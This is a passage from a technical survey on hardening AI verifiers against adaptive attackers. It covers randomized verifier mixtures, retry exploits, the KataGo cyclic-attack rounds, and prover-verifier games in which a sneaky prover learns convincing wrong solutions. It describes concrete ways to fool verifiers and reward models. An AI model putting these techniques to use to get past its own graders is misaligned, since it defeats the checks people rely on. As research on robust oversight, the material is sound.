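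That equilibrium requires the attacker to make moves that gain it nothing, since the classifier answers −1 for every input. If each move carries even a small penalty, the attacker will leave the inputs alone. The verifier can then label all three positions correctly, which gives the attacker a reason to move them again, so no pair of single strategies is stable when moves are penalized.

Pinot and colleagues prove this in general for an attacker that is penalized for each input it moves, or for how far it moves them. This attacker moves only the inputs it can push across the boundary. The strip just inside the +1 side then contains only inputs labelled −1, so the verifier's best response is to relabel the strip, and the old attack stops being optimal. They also conclude that an attack designed to work on any unknown classifier always does worse than one tailored to a known classifier. Balcan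 and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Pinot's to the assumption that moving inputs is penalized, since the attacker in their own model shifts inputs even when the prediction stays the same.

In Pal and Vidal's game, the equilibrium defence picks at random among the best shifts, but always using the same one of them works just as well. The attacker has the same best response to every defence, so it gains nothing from knowing the shift.

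With three or more classes, even a verifier with unlimited choice may need a mixture. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example in which the attacker can bring inputs from three classes to the same point. The robust classifier gives each class there a probability of one third, but always answering with the same class would do equally well. Now suppose the classes are slightly further apart, so that the attacker can bring any two together but not all three. A fixed classifier has to favour one class at each of the three meeting places, so at most one class can be safe at both of its own, and at least two thirds of the inputs are open to attack. Tossing a coin at each meeting place reduces this to one half.

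*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who change their own data to get a favourable decision. It lists conditions under which choosing randomly among classifiers beats every fixed classifier. One condition is that at least two classifiers are equally good but share no best response, so some people can't game both at once. The three-exploit game meets this condition because all three settings concede 1 and each has a different best exploit.

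A verifier that accepts or rejects has only two classes, so if attackers face no penalty for needless changes, the case for a mixture depends mostly on limited capacity. Many language-model attackers do face a penalty. Kim and Lee, for example, penalize the translator for drifting from its starting model.

### Ways to deploy a mixture

The most direct way to deploy a mixture is to draw one of the saved verifiers at random for each case, which adds storage but hardly any compute. Any attack's success rate is then an average of its success rates against the individual verifiers. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a random draw is therefore never less robust than the weakest verifier in the mixture.

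Pinot and colleagues prove that a mixture can improve on any single classifier. They find the best attack on the classifier, then train a second classifier as a best response to that attack. Adding the second classifier with a small enough weight always lowers the worst-case loss, after accounting for the attacker's penalty for changing inputs. If that penalty is 0.1 per changed input, the original classifier has to keep more than 90% of the weight. The theorem doesn't determine how large the improvement is.

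Experiments disagree on how much a mixture improves accuracy under attack. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy on a standard set of small images, compared with 42% for one classifier trained on attacks. In 2021, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures differently, tested them with a more thorough attack, and found a gain of just over one percentage point. Training took four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Any attack might miss some weaknesses, so the smaller gain is probably the safer guide.

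Averaging the members' scores and accepting anything above a threshold gives a consistent verdict, but it can be worse than using any single member. Suppose there are two problems, and the attacker has one wrong solution for each. Verifier A scores the first solution 0.9 and the second 0.2, and verifier B scores them the other way round. With a threshold of 0.5, each verifier accepts one wrong solution, and a random draw accepts half of them on average. The averaged score is 0.55 for both, so the averaged verifier accepts both. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* constructs a case of this kind with two linear classifiers. If the attacker's reward is the score itself, though, averaging gives the same expected reward as a random draw. (Averaging the members' weights is a different operation, which for neural networks doesn't in general give the same verdicts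 as averaging their scores.)

A majority vote is another option. In the three-exploit game, setting 1 always rejects a wrong solution made with exploit 1 and setting 2 always accepts it, so the half-strength check in setting 3 decides the vote. The same holds for the other two exploits, so the vote amounts to three half-strength checks. Like the random draw, it lets through half the attacks and, if a half-strength check flags only solutions that the full-strength one would also flag, wrongly rejects 3% of honest work. One verifier of this size couldn't learn that combination, but three networks can provide it at three times the compute.

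However, the vote always gives the same result for a given solution, so an attacker that learns which solutions get past the half-strength checks can get them past the vote every time. A random draw still rejects those solutions a third of the time, when it picks the setting with the full-strength check. Pinot and colleagues note that adaptive attacks defeated earlier defences that combined classifiers by voting.

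*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a guarantee for replacing a random classifier with a majority vote in critical decisions, where the same input should always get the same label. The developer draws t sets of random choices in advance, and the classifier always returns the majority verdict over them. If t is large enough relative to the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has, the vote is very likely to do about as well under attack as the original random classifier. The logarithm appears because the chance that the draws misrepresent a given option shrinks exponentially with t.

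For a written solution of 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a vocabulary of 100,000, the logarithm of the number of possible solutions is about 5,800, so the bound requires thousands of draws. A developer with a few dozen saved verifiers could instead run all of them and take a weighted vote. Either way, the vote rejects any solution that 40% of the verifiers accept and accepts any that 60% accept. In the three-exploit game, each exploit succeeds half the time against the equilibrium mixture, so small errors in individual verifiers could decide the result.

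Distillation trains one network to imitate the mixture. Neural fictitious self-play does something similar throughout training. One network learns best responses, and a second learns to copy the first one's past choices, so the second approximates the average strategy. With either method, the imitating network outputs probabilities, and the developer still has to draw each verdict at random from them, because always choosing the likelier verdict would amount to a vote among the verifiers.

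The copy also needs enough capacity. To imitate the equal mixture in the three-exploit game, one network would have to run checks for all three exploits, but the game assumes a verifier of that size can't. If the copy's acceptance probability were within 0.02 of the mixture's on every possible solution, no attack could gain more than two percentage points over its success rate against the mixture. But training keeps the error small only on solutions like those in the training data, and an attacker looks for solutions where the error is large.

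Neural population learning (NeuPL), the shared-network method from the Goofspiel comparison, takes an extra input that selects which member of the population to play. This saves storage, but the developer still has to pick the member at random and hide the choice from the attacker.

### One larger network

A single network can also replace a mixture if it is much larger than the members. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, prove a version of this. They start from the observation that a payoff that isn't convex or concave in a network's weights can still be linear in what the network computes. If a verifier's payoff is its average score on correct solutions minus its average score on wrong ones, for example, then averaging two verifiers' scores averages their payoffs. The proof has three steps:

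1. Let each side use averages of its networks' outputs, or random mixtures if its networks generate samples. The sets of available strategies are then convex, and a classical minimax theorem shows that the game has a value. In general, reaching it takes a whole collection of networks on each side.
2. Show that a finite collection comes close. If K members are drawn at random from the ideal mixture, the payoff against any one opponent is off by an amount proportional to 1/√K. Controlling the error against all opponents at once takes at most (4D²d/ε²) ln(6RL/ε²) members. Here ε is the error allowed, D is the most that a player can change the payoff by switching strategy, and d is the number of weights in the opponent's network. R bounds the size of the weights, and L limits how fast the payoff changes with them.
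3. Build one wide network that contains the K members side by side. If the members output scores, its last layer averages them, and it needs about K times as many weights. If they generate samples, the wide network takes a random number between 0 and 1 as input, and each interval of that range activates a different member.

The combined theorem covers a pair of networks with p weights each. In games with the required structure, some such pair is an equilibrium to within ε against opponents that have about

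Cε√(p / log(R√p/ε))

weights, where C is a constant. (The error also includes a small term that shrinks as R grows.) The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With p = 10 billion, ε = 0.1, R = 100 and C = 1, it covers opponents with about 2,300 weights. In prover-verifier training the attacker is usually larger than the verifier, which the theorem doesn't cover. In step 2, an attacker with a million weights and payoffs between 0 and 1 would call for more than 400 million verifiers at ε = 0.1. Gidel and colleagues expect the number to be much smaller in practice.

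The theorem also shows only that a good pair exists, not that training finds it. When this was tested on a version of Blotto with three battlefields, small networks trained by gradient descent-ascent became steadily harder to exploit. The test opponent was a best response to 5,000 sampled strategies.

The averaging step needs a linear structure that accept-or-reject verdicts don't have, because averaging scores and then applying a threshold can change the result. A wide verifier could still play a true mixture by taking a random number as input, as in step 3, but the random draw would then happen inside the network. Greater size is more useful if the network can learn checks that no member had room for. In the three-exploit game, a verifier with twice the capacity could run all three checks at full strength, and its only loss would come from rejecting 6% of honest work.

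### Retries and fixed draws

All of these success rates assume one attempt per problem. If a rejected attacker can try again and the verifier makes a new draw each time, the attempts are independent. With a success rate of p per attempt, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.5, at least one of five attempts succeeds about 97% of the time. Even at p = 0.1, an attacker needs only 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

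The developer could instead make one draw per problem and keep it for every attempt. This helps against an attacker that resubmits the same solution, because the verdict never changes, but it makes things worse against one that switches exploits. The table shows the chance of at least one success in the three-exploit game.

| Attempts | New draw each time | One draw per problem, same solution each time | One draw per problem, different exploits |
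|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% | 100% |

Every setting has one exploit that it never catches, so an attacker that tries all three exploits against the same setting is certain to succeed. Keeping one draw per user is worse, because after a few attempts the user knows which exploit works and can use it on every later problem, as if the developer had deployed a single setting.

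Another option is to use a secret key to compute the draw from the solution's text. Resubmitting the same text then gives the same verdict, but even a small rewording causes a new draw, so five reworded attempts again succeed about 97% of the time.

To keep the rate at 50%, the operator has to stop accepting solutions to a problem after the first rejection. The 3% of honest solvers whose work the verifier wrongly rejects then get no second chance, unless a person reviews the rejections. If one submission in a hundred is an attack, only about 14% of the rejected solutions will come from attackers.

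## Robustness to past adversaries and to new ones

Mixtures, votes and larger networks are ways to stop the attacks that a hardening run has found. Once the developer deploys the verifier, people will also try attacks that the run never found, and a verifier that does well against the old attacks will stop only some of the new ones.

### When old results carry over

Suppose a verifier mixture y holds every one of K saved attackers to a success rate of at most s. An attacker that picks among the saved ones with probabilities x₁, …, x_K then succeeds at a rate of

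Σᵢ xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ ≤ Σᵢ xᵢs = s.

Expected success is linear in the mixture, so K tests settle the matter for every possible mixture of the K attackers.

The guarantee stretches a little further. Let bⱼ be the success rate of a new attack against verifier j, and suppose some mixture x of old attackers comes within d of it:

bⱼ ≤ Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ + d, for every verifier j in the mixture y.

Averaging both sides over y shows that the new attack's success rate is at most s + d. The new attack can reach this bound. In the double oracle run where a verifier mixture held exploits 1 and 3 to a success rate of 1/3, exploit 2 succeeded 5/6 of the time. Exploit 2's success rate was exactly 1/2 higher than exploit 1's against both saved settings, so the bound was 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6.

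Robustness to past attacks doesn't guarantee anything about an attack that isn't close to any mixture of them, because the new attack's row in the payoff matrix can hold any numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier rows contain. An attack that combines two old exploits in one solution is also a new row, because a mixture uses only one exploit per case.

This bound is hard to use because d is unknown until someone runs the new attack against the verifiers, and that run already measures the attack's success rate. With a single deployed network, the condition is only that the new attack does at most d better than some old one against that network, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

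One way to bound d in advance is to compare the attackers' outputs. If, for every set of outputs, the new attacker's probability of producing one of them differs from the old mixture's by at most d, then no verifier's acceptance rate can be more than d higher on the new attacker's outputs. But an attacker that changes one word in every old solution may produce nothing that the old attackers ever produced. Then d is 1 and the bound rules nothing out, although most readers would call it the same attack.

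If a verifier rejects all of 300 held-out outputs from an old attacker, the developer can be 95% confident that this attacker's success rate is below 1%. This bound accounts for chance in sampling, but it applies only if the attacker stays the same.

An attacker that trains against a verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's rare mistakes. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts one in a thousand of an old attacker's outputs. A new attacker that learned to produce only those outputs would succeed every time, using only outputs the old attacker could also have produced. The new attacker isn't a mixture of old ones, because mixing changes how often each attacker plays, not which of its outputs it sends.

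### Nine rounds on a Go program

The most thorough test of how well hardening carries over to new adversaries seems to be in the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. It generally plays better with more search steps per move, called visits, and about 64 visits are enough for its recent networks to play better than any human.

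*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a network that beats KataGo despite being much smaller. It lures KataGo into forming a loop of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo evaluates the loop as safe until it can no longer prevent the capture. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. The attacker otherwise loses to amateurs, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

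Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to train the weakness away. KataGo plays the part of the verifier, and the attacker's win rate is the attack success rate. Each of their nine rounds had two steps:

1. Fine-tune the previous defender. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the attacker stops improving.
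2. Fine-tune the previous attacker against a frozen copy of the new defender. The defender starts with very few visits and gets more as the attacker improves.

The attacker could run the defender's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker, a share chosen through preliminary experiments. With a share of 20% or more, the defender often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and with 5% or less, it learned the defence more slowly. Because the defender learns only from its own moves, a game against the attacker yields half as much training data as a game against itself, so the 18% of games made up about 10% of the data.

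The defenders also kept the games from all earlier rounds in their training data. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but it makes the defender's training resemble fictitious play, where each new verifier trains on the pool of past attacks. The attacker trained only against the latest defender, as the provers do in Kirchner and colleagues' loop.

Defending took much less compute than attacking. Over the nine rounds, the defenders used 282 GPU-days and the attackers 5,114. In round 4, the defender needed 8 GPU-days and the attacker that followed needed 1,195.

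### The cross-play matrix

Tseng and colleagues then played every attacker against every defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. The attackers usually beat the defenders from earlier rounds.

The last defender lost only a few percent of its games against attacks it had seen, but it did much worse against attackers it hadn't trained on. The table includes the ninth attacker, which Tseng and colleagues trained against the last defender, and two fresh attackers that had no access to the defenders from rounds 1 to 8. One of the fresh attackers started from a checkpoint of the original attacker saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, and the other started from the finished original.

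| Attacker | Last defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Fresh, from the early checkpoint | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Fresh, from the early checkpoint | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Fresh, from the finished original | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Fresh, from the finished original | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

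The defender's total in the last column includes KataGo's original training and all the attackers it trained against, so the percentages are smaller than if the total included only the hardening. The ninth attacker alone took 1,005 GPU-days to train, more than three times as many as all nine defence steps combined.

Both fresh attackers searched with 600 visits against the defender's 512, but they did not win simply by looking further ahead. With only 64 visits, each still won more than half of its games.

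### Neither a cycle nor convergence

The last defender still beat all of the first eight attackers, whereas in a cycle old attacks would start working again. The matrix looks more like that of the invented loop in which both sides improve a little each round, with strong late attackers and defenders.

Nine rounds are too few to rule out a longer cycle, and a defender that keeps its old training games is unlikely to forget a defence quickly. The attackers' results are better evidence against cycling, because later attackers still beat the old defenders even though the attackers' data from earlier rounds was dropped from training each time.

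The loop hadn't converged either. At equilibrium, a newly trained attacker would do no better than a mixture of the saved ones. But the saved attackers won a few percent of their games against the last defender, while the newly trained ninth attacker won 42% even at 65,536 visits. In the notation above, s was a few points and d was close to 40.

Limited capacity caused the trouble in the three-exploit game, because a setting that guarded fully against one exploit had to leave another open. The Go network had enough capacity to defend at once against all the attacks it had trained on, but its defences didn't cover the next variant. A mixture of the saved defenders wouldn't have covered it either, because the ninth attacker beat every one of them.

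The run also shows how a weak attacker can make a defender look safe. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they trained on, so a developer who stopped after any of those rounds could have reported a low attack success rate. But the ninth attacker, which got more training, beat all three defenders, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers got stuck refining the first partly successful strategy they found. A defender may not learn much from training against such an attacker. In round 9, the defender won about 97% of its training games throughout.

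### Variants of one attack

All nine attackers won by capturing a loop of stones, and they differed mostly in the shape of the group inside the loop. The second attacker built a very large inner group, attackers 4 to 6 built a small one at the edge of their own territory, and the ninth settled on a small diamond. KataGo had to learn to beat each variant separately, whereas a person who knows how to beat one can beat them all, usually by capturing the inner group before the attacker can capture the loop.

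The attacks are similar partly because each attacker started from the one before. The new attacker that started from the early checkpoint is a better test, because that checkpoint didn't yet use loops. It still found a loop attack, in which the loop runs through pairs of stones that are normally safe connections. But the checkpoint came from the training run that first discovered loops, so it may already have been biased toward them.

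David Wu, who develops KataGo, thinks that networks of this kind all learn the same wrong rule for deciding whether a group of stones is alive. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread about the human replication of the attack, another player objected that this was a guess, since nobody had looked inside the networks for such a rule. The evidence from Tseng and colleagues is also about how the networks play, so it can't settle whether Wu is right. It does show that the mistake is very specific, since a network that plays at the level of top professionals misjudged a loop even on a small 11×11 board.

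A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post presenting these results, suggested that some of the attacks instead work by delaying the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. That would fit the fresh attackers, which almost stopped winning once the defender searched more deeply, but not the ninth attacker, which kept winning at 65,536 visits.

It matters which explanation is right, because a single wrong rule might have a single fix. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* said KataGo might have one or two bugs that some adversarial training would remove, or so many errors that a new attacker could always find another. The result after nine rounds was somewhere between these possibilities, because training on examples hadn't removed a mistake that a beginner could learn to avoid in a single lesson.

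### What the training bought

The hardening increased the compute needed for an attack, but only when the defender searched deeply. At 256 visits, the fresh attacker from the early checkpoint was winning over 60% of its games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the original KataGo. Going from 256 to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the compute, and the attacker levelled off at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits. The original attacker, by contrast, had quickly extended its wins to high visit counts once it found the loop.

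An outsider who doesn't have the chain of intermediate defenders may therefore find the last one hard to beat at high visit counts. This gives some protection, but Tseng and colleagues warn against treating a plateau in an attacker's training as a limit. The original attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved. The ninth attacker, which never trained against a defender using more than 512 visits, shows that a winning strategy exists at 65,536 visits.

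Tseng and colleagues propose a measure called training-compute robustness, the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Researchers can only put an upper limit on it, since a better training method might need less. For a 50% win rate, the limit is never more than the compute used to train the defender, because a copy of the defender wins half the time. For an 81% win rate against the last defender at 512 visits, the limit is about 5% of the compute used to train that defender.

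The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the hardened one in 66% of games, although the hardened one still plays better than any human. So the original KataGo beats the hardened one, which beats the original attacker, which beats the original KataGo, and Go is therefore non-transitive even where the attackers and defenders don't cycle.

### Hand-built positions

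KataGo's developer had been using a lighter defence since December 2022. He started 0.08% of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with a loop already on the board. This reduces ordinary strength far less than giving 18% of games to an attacker, and the networks kept getting stronger overall. But someone has to recognize each kind of attack and write down positions for it.

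The results against attackers retrained on each network, all with KataGo at 4,096 visits, were:

| KataGo network | Positions added by then | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% |
| May 2023 | Loops based on the original attack | 47% |
| December 2023 | More loops, including some that online players found | 65% |
| May 2024 | Positions from two attackers trained against the December network | 75% |

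The attackers' training settings and starting points differed, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean the networks got worse. At 65,536 visits, the May 2024 network lost 56% of its games. *Beyond the Board* describes the December network as harder to attack than before but still not fully defended.

One of the two attackers that led to the last patch used a non-cyclic strategy, the gift attack. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating the board then stopped KataGo from taking stones back. The attack won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits. After the patch, it won none of 200 games, and the win rate of the patched loop attack at 4,096 visits also fell, from 65% to 3%.

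Those 200 games illustrate the difference between new samples and new attackers. They support a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1.5% on the gift attack's success rate. That limit doesn't apply to other attacks, and 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning produced a loop attack that won 75% of the time.

### A different architecture

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer combines information only from nearby points on the board. Wu had suggested this might be why they misjudge large loops. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can influence every other part directly.

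Before further training, the original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78% against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuned attacker also did well against a small convolutional network trained in the same way, so it wasn't exploiting a quirk of transformers. The researchers conclude that the convolutional design doesn't cause the weakness. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that choose moves exactly as it does. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

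Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They played 30 games against the original attacker from each of 24 positions that already contained a loop. The mixed network lost 24% of these games, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network of the same depth.

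But the attacker in this test stayed fixed. The pure transformer and KataGo with its hand-built positions had also done well against the original attacker, until someone retrained the attacker. The mixed network's 24% is an estimate of s, and the test gives no indication of the size of d.

In the peer-reviewed version of the nine-round study, published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues still find that no defence withstood adaptive attacks. By August 2026, AI Sensei had announced to users of its Go analysis service, in *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, that KataGo had since released a transformer design with much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The announcement is about playing strength, and there don't seem to be any published results on whether the new networks resist a freshly trained attacker.

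### Is Go a good guide to verifiers?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there than elsewhere. The program is far better than any human on average, the attacker has a limited set of legal moves each turn, and in a zero-sum game there is no basic conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit. They expect robustness to be harder still in open-ended applications.

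That argument is reasonable, but verifiers have some advantages that Go programs don't. A Go program has to move, whereas a verifier can reject a doubtful solution or pass it to a person, though this inconveniences some honest users. An attacker in Go can also steer the game toward a strange position over many moves, reacting to each reply, while a verifier may judge a single finished solution. However, an attacker has more options against a verifier, because a page of free text can take many more forms than a Go move.

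Robustness also depends on how much access attackers have. In these experiments, they could play any number of games against a frozen copy of their opponent. The operator of a deployed verifier can limit the number of attempts and retrain when attacks start to succeed. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying defences that update in this way.

Nine rounds are also too few to rule out that more would help. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient. Producing the attacks was the bottleneck, and they suggest looking for faster attack methods or using PSRO, which trains against mixtures of saved opponents. Nobody appears to have tried either at this scale in Go.

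Results on small Go boards hint that it is possible to exhaust the attacks when the game is small. None of the attackers won with its characteristic attack on a board smaller than 11×11, and KataGo plays close to perfectly on an 8×8 board, which leaves little to exploit. This is weak evidence, because such small boards made up less than 6% of the attackers' training games. A verifier that accepts only short answers in a fixed format might still be closer to the small-board case than one that reads whatever a language model writes.

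## Round-by-round hardening of verifiers in language-model training

Hardening loops for language-model verifiers are harder to compare than attacks and defenses in Go, where one network plays against another and the final score determines the winner. Some researchers retrain the verifier from scratch in every round, while others keep its weights. Some train it on every past attack, while others respond only to the latest one. They also measure success differently, so a falling curve may not mean the same thing in two studies.

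### Prover-verifier games

In 2021, Anil and colleagues trained small networks on two algorithmic tasks. In one, the verifier decides whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover can send it a message. The networks trained together by gradient steps, each on its own loss, and learned a sensible protocol in which the message is a pair of coordinates. If there is a plus, the prover sends its position and the verifier checks that spot. If there isn't one, the prover sends the position of the patch that looks most like a plus, and the verifier rejects it.

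To test the result, they froze the verifier and optimized the messages directly to convince it, without a prover network. The protocol still worked, whereas verifiers that had trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive. This method searches for a best response to one fixed verifier. It is a demanding test because each message has to work on only one image, while a prover network needs a single set of weights that works on all of them. But a pair of coordinates gives an attacker far fewer options than a written solution does.

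Kirchner and colleagues applied the prover-verifier game to language models in 2024. The prover and verifier start each round from the same initial weights, so only the verifier's training data carries over between rounds. That data contains equal numbers of solutions from the initial prover and every later one, and half of each prover's solutions are incorrect. The total number of solutions stays fixed, so each prover's share shrinks every round, reaching one fifth by the fifth.

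The verifier therefore follows something close to fictitious play, while the prover trains against only the current verifier. Because each new verifier starts from fresh weights, an exploit can't return because the verifier forgot an earlier defence. A returning exploit would instead point to limited verifier capacity or to examples of that exploit making up too small a share of the training data.

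Each round of prover training ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining compute, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions as the rounds went on. But the two provers share one set of weights, so the extra steps might come from a conflict between the two roles.

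To check this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that only ever played the sneaky role, against verifiers from all five rounds. They used three different rewards:

- The reward from the main experiment, which gives a fixed penalty to any solution that scores below the batch average.
- A reward that equals the verifier's score if the solution is wrong, as the role requires, and a fixed penalty if it is right.
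- The verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution is correct.

All three attackers needed more steps against later verifiers. Against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, none of them found an exploit within 8,000 steps, except in round 0. Against verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size, the attackers with the first and third rewards kept finding exploits until round 4, the last of the five rounds.

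This measure resembles the training-compute robustness that Tseng and colleagues proposed for Go and has the same weakness. An attacker that finds nothing in 8,000 steps might succeed with more, as the original Go attacker did. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete and suggest adding standard attacks on language models.

In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover of the same size can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

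When the prover trained with the second reward throughout, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and didn't start rising until round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness. If so, style is like a non-robust feature in Balcan and colleagues' classifier, in that the attacker can reverse whatever the verifier learned about it.

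They also tested the verifiers without an attacker. They gave each round's verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from that round's helpful prover, and checked whether the solution it scored highest was correct. The top-scored solution was correct more often in later rounds. But the prover also changes between rounds, so the improvement may come from its solutions becoming easier to judge.

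People also judged solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. Their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds, and their judging time fell. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the initial model's, and many more of them were correct. A prover trained only for correctness solved even more problems, but people struggled to check its work.

People judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately over the rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. When GPT-4 rated short pieces of these solutions, the worst piece stayed clearly wrong but the average piece improved, so the mistakes were becoming more localized. Because the human judges never trained on the attacks, their falling accuracy means that attackers seem to have improved in general, which fits steady progress better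 than a cycle. Hardening the verifier may therefore have made its attacker better at misleading people.

### Classifiers and nonsense text

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, hardened classifiers built from older open language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. The tasks included detecting spam and choosing the less harmful of two chatbot conversations. Their attacker is a search procedure with no weights to train. It starts afresh for each input, using the classifier's gradients to choose ten nonsense tokens to add to the end.

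Each round adds 200 new attacks on the current classifier to a pool of all earlier ones. The classifier then continues training from its current weights on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool. Once the pool holds more than 800 attacks, the sampling favours recent attacks and those with a high loss. Each attack gets a weight of exp(0.005r), where r is the average of its rank by recency and its rank by loss. An attack one round older ranks 200 places lower by recency, which lowers r by 100, so at the same loss rank it gets e^(−0.5), or 61%, of the weight.

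This rule is a compromise between training on the latest attacks and training on all of them. It protects somewhat against forgetting, because an old attack that starts working again has a high loss and moves up the ranking. Howe and colleagues also increased the search from 8 to 64 steps per attack over the run, because attacks of fixed strength soon stopped succeeding.

On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to become equally robust. Each attack success rate comes from new attacks on a saved classifier, so it is a valid estimate of exploitability, but only for this kind of attack.

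Howe and colleagues then tried attacks that the classifiers hadn't trained against.

| Attack used in the test | Did the robustness carry over? |
|---|---|
| Same search with 128 steps | Yes, at every model size |
| Weaker search without gradients, text still added at the end | Yes, at every model size |
| Same search, text inserted 90% of the way through the input | Mostly for large models, less for small ones |
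| Same search, text added at the start | Not reliably for any model |

The last row most closely matches the fresh attackers in Go. Most people would consider moving the nonsense from the end of an input to its start a minor change, but the classifier had to learn the defence again. That test was expensive, so it was run on only one training seed. A developer who tested only a second search method would have concluded that the robustness was general.

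Training against a weak attacker was much less useful. When small models trained against random strings, the gradient search's success rate against them fell only from above 95% to below 75%, and large models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models simply learned to treat strange endings as suspicious, and that large models had less need to learn this.

Howe and colleagues also estimated how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. When they plotted attacker compute against defender compute on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, an attacker would need only 41% more compute each time the defender doubled its training. Larger models took more compute to attack at any given level of defence, so Howe and colleagues expect that the defender could have the advantage at a large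 enough size if the trend continues. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack changed.

### Process reward models

A process reward model grades each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one against a generator that turns correct steps into wrong ones. The two models alternate, taking five gradient steps per turn and keeping their weights between turns. Half of the solution steps used to train the grader are correct, and the other half come from current and past versions of the generator. The generator trains against only the current grader. This choice of opponents is similar to that in the prover-verifier game, but the rounds are far shorter.

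The grader earns 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns 1 for a wrong step that the grader accepts, 0 for one it rejects, and −1 if the step is still correct. Juneja and colleagues emphasize that these rewards don't sum to zero. However, whenever the generator's step is wrong, its reward plus half of the grader's is ½, so the game is zero-sum after rescaling in those cases.

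They prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, and they claim that the optimistic gradient method converges to it exponentially fast. The argument for convergence goes as follows:

1. Treat each player's strategy as a probability distribution over outputs, which it can adjust freely.
2. Penalize each player for moving away from its starting model and reward it for keeping its outputs varied. Each player's objective then becomes strongly concave in its own strategy, so it has a single best response.
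3. Conclude that the two players' gradients together are strongly monotone, which roughly means that they always pull play toward a single point.
4. Apply known results on the optimistic gradient method, which converges exponentially under this condition.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 in general. Suppose one player maximizes xy − 0.05x² and the other maximizes xy − 0.05y². Each objective is strongly concave in that player's own variable, and x = y = 0 is an equilibrium. But at (1, 1) both gradients are 0.9, so both players move away from the equilibrium and keep going. In a zero-sum game the interaction terms cancel and the step is valid. Since this game is so close to zero-sum, a more careful proof might work.

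Even a corrected theorem would have little bearing on the trained grader. It concerns the game with the penalties, whose equilibrium differs from that of the original game. It also assumes that both players update simultaneously, but in training one is frozen while the other learns. Neural networks also can't adjust their output probabilities freely. Juneja and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

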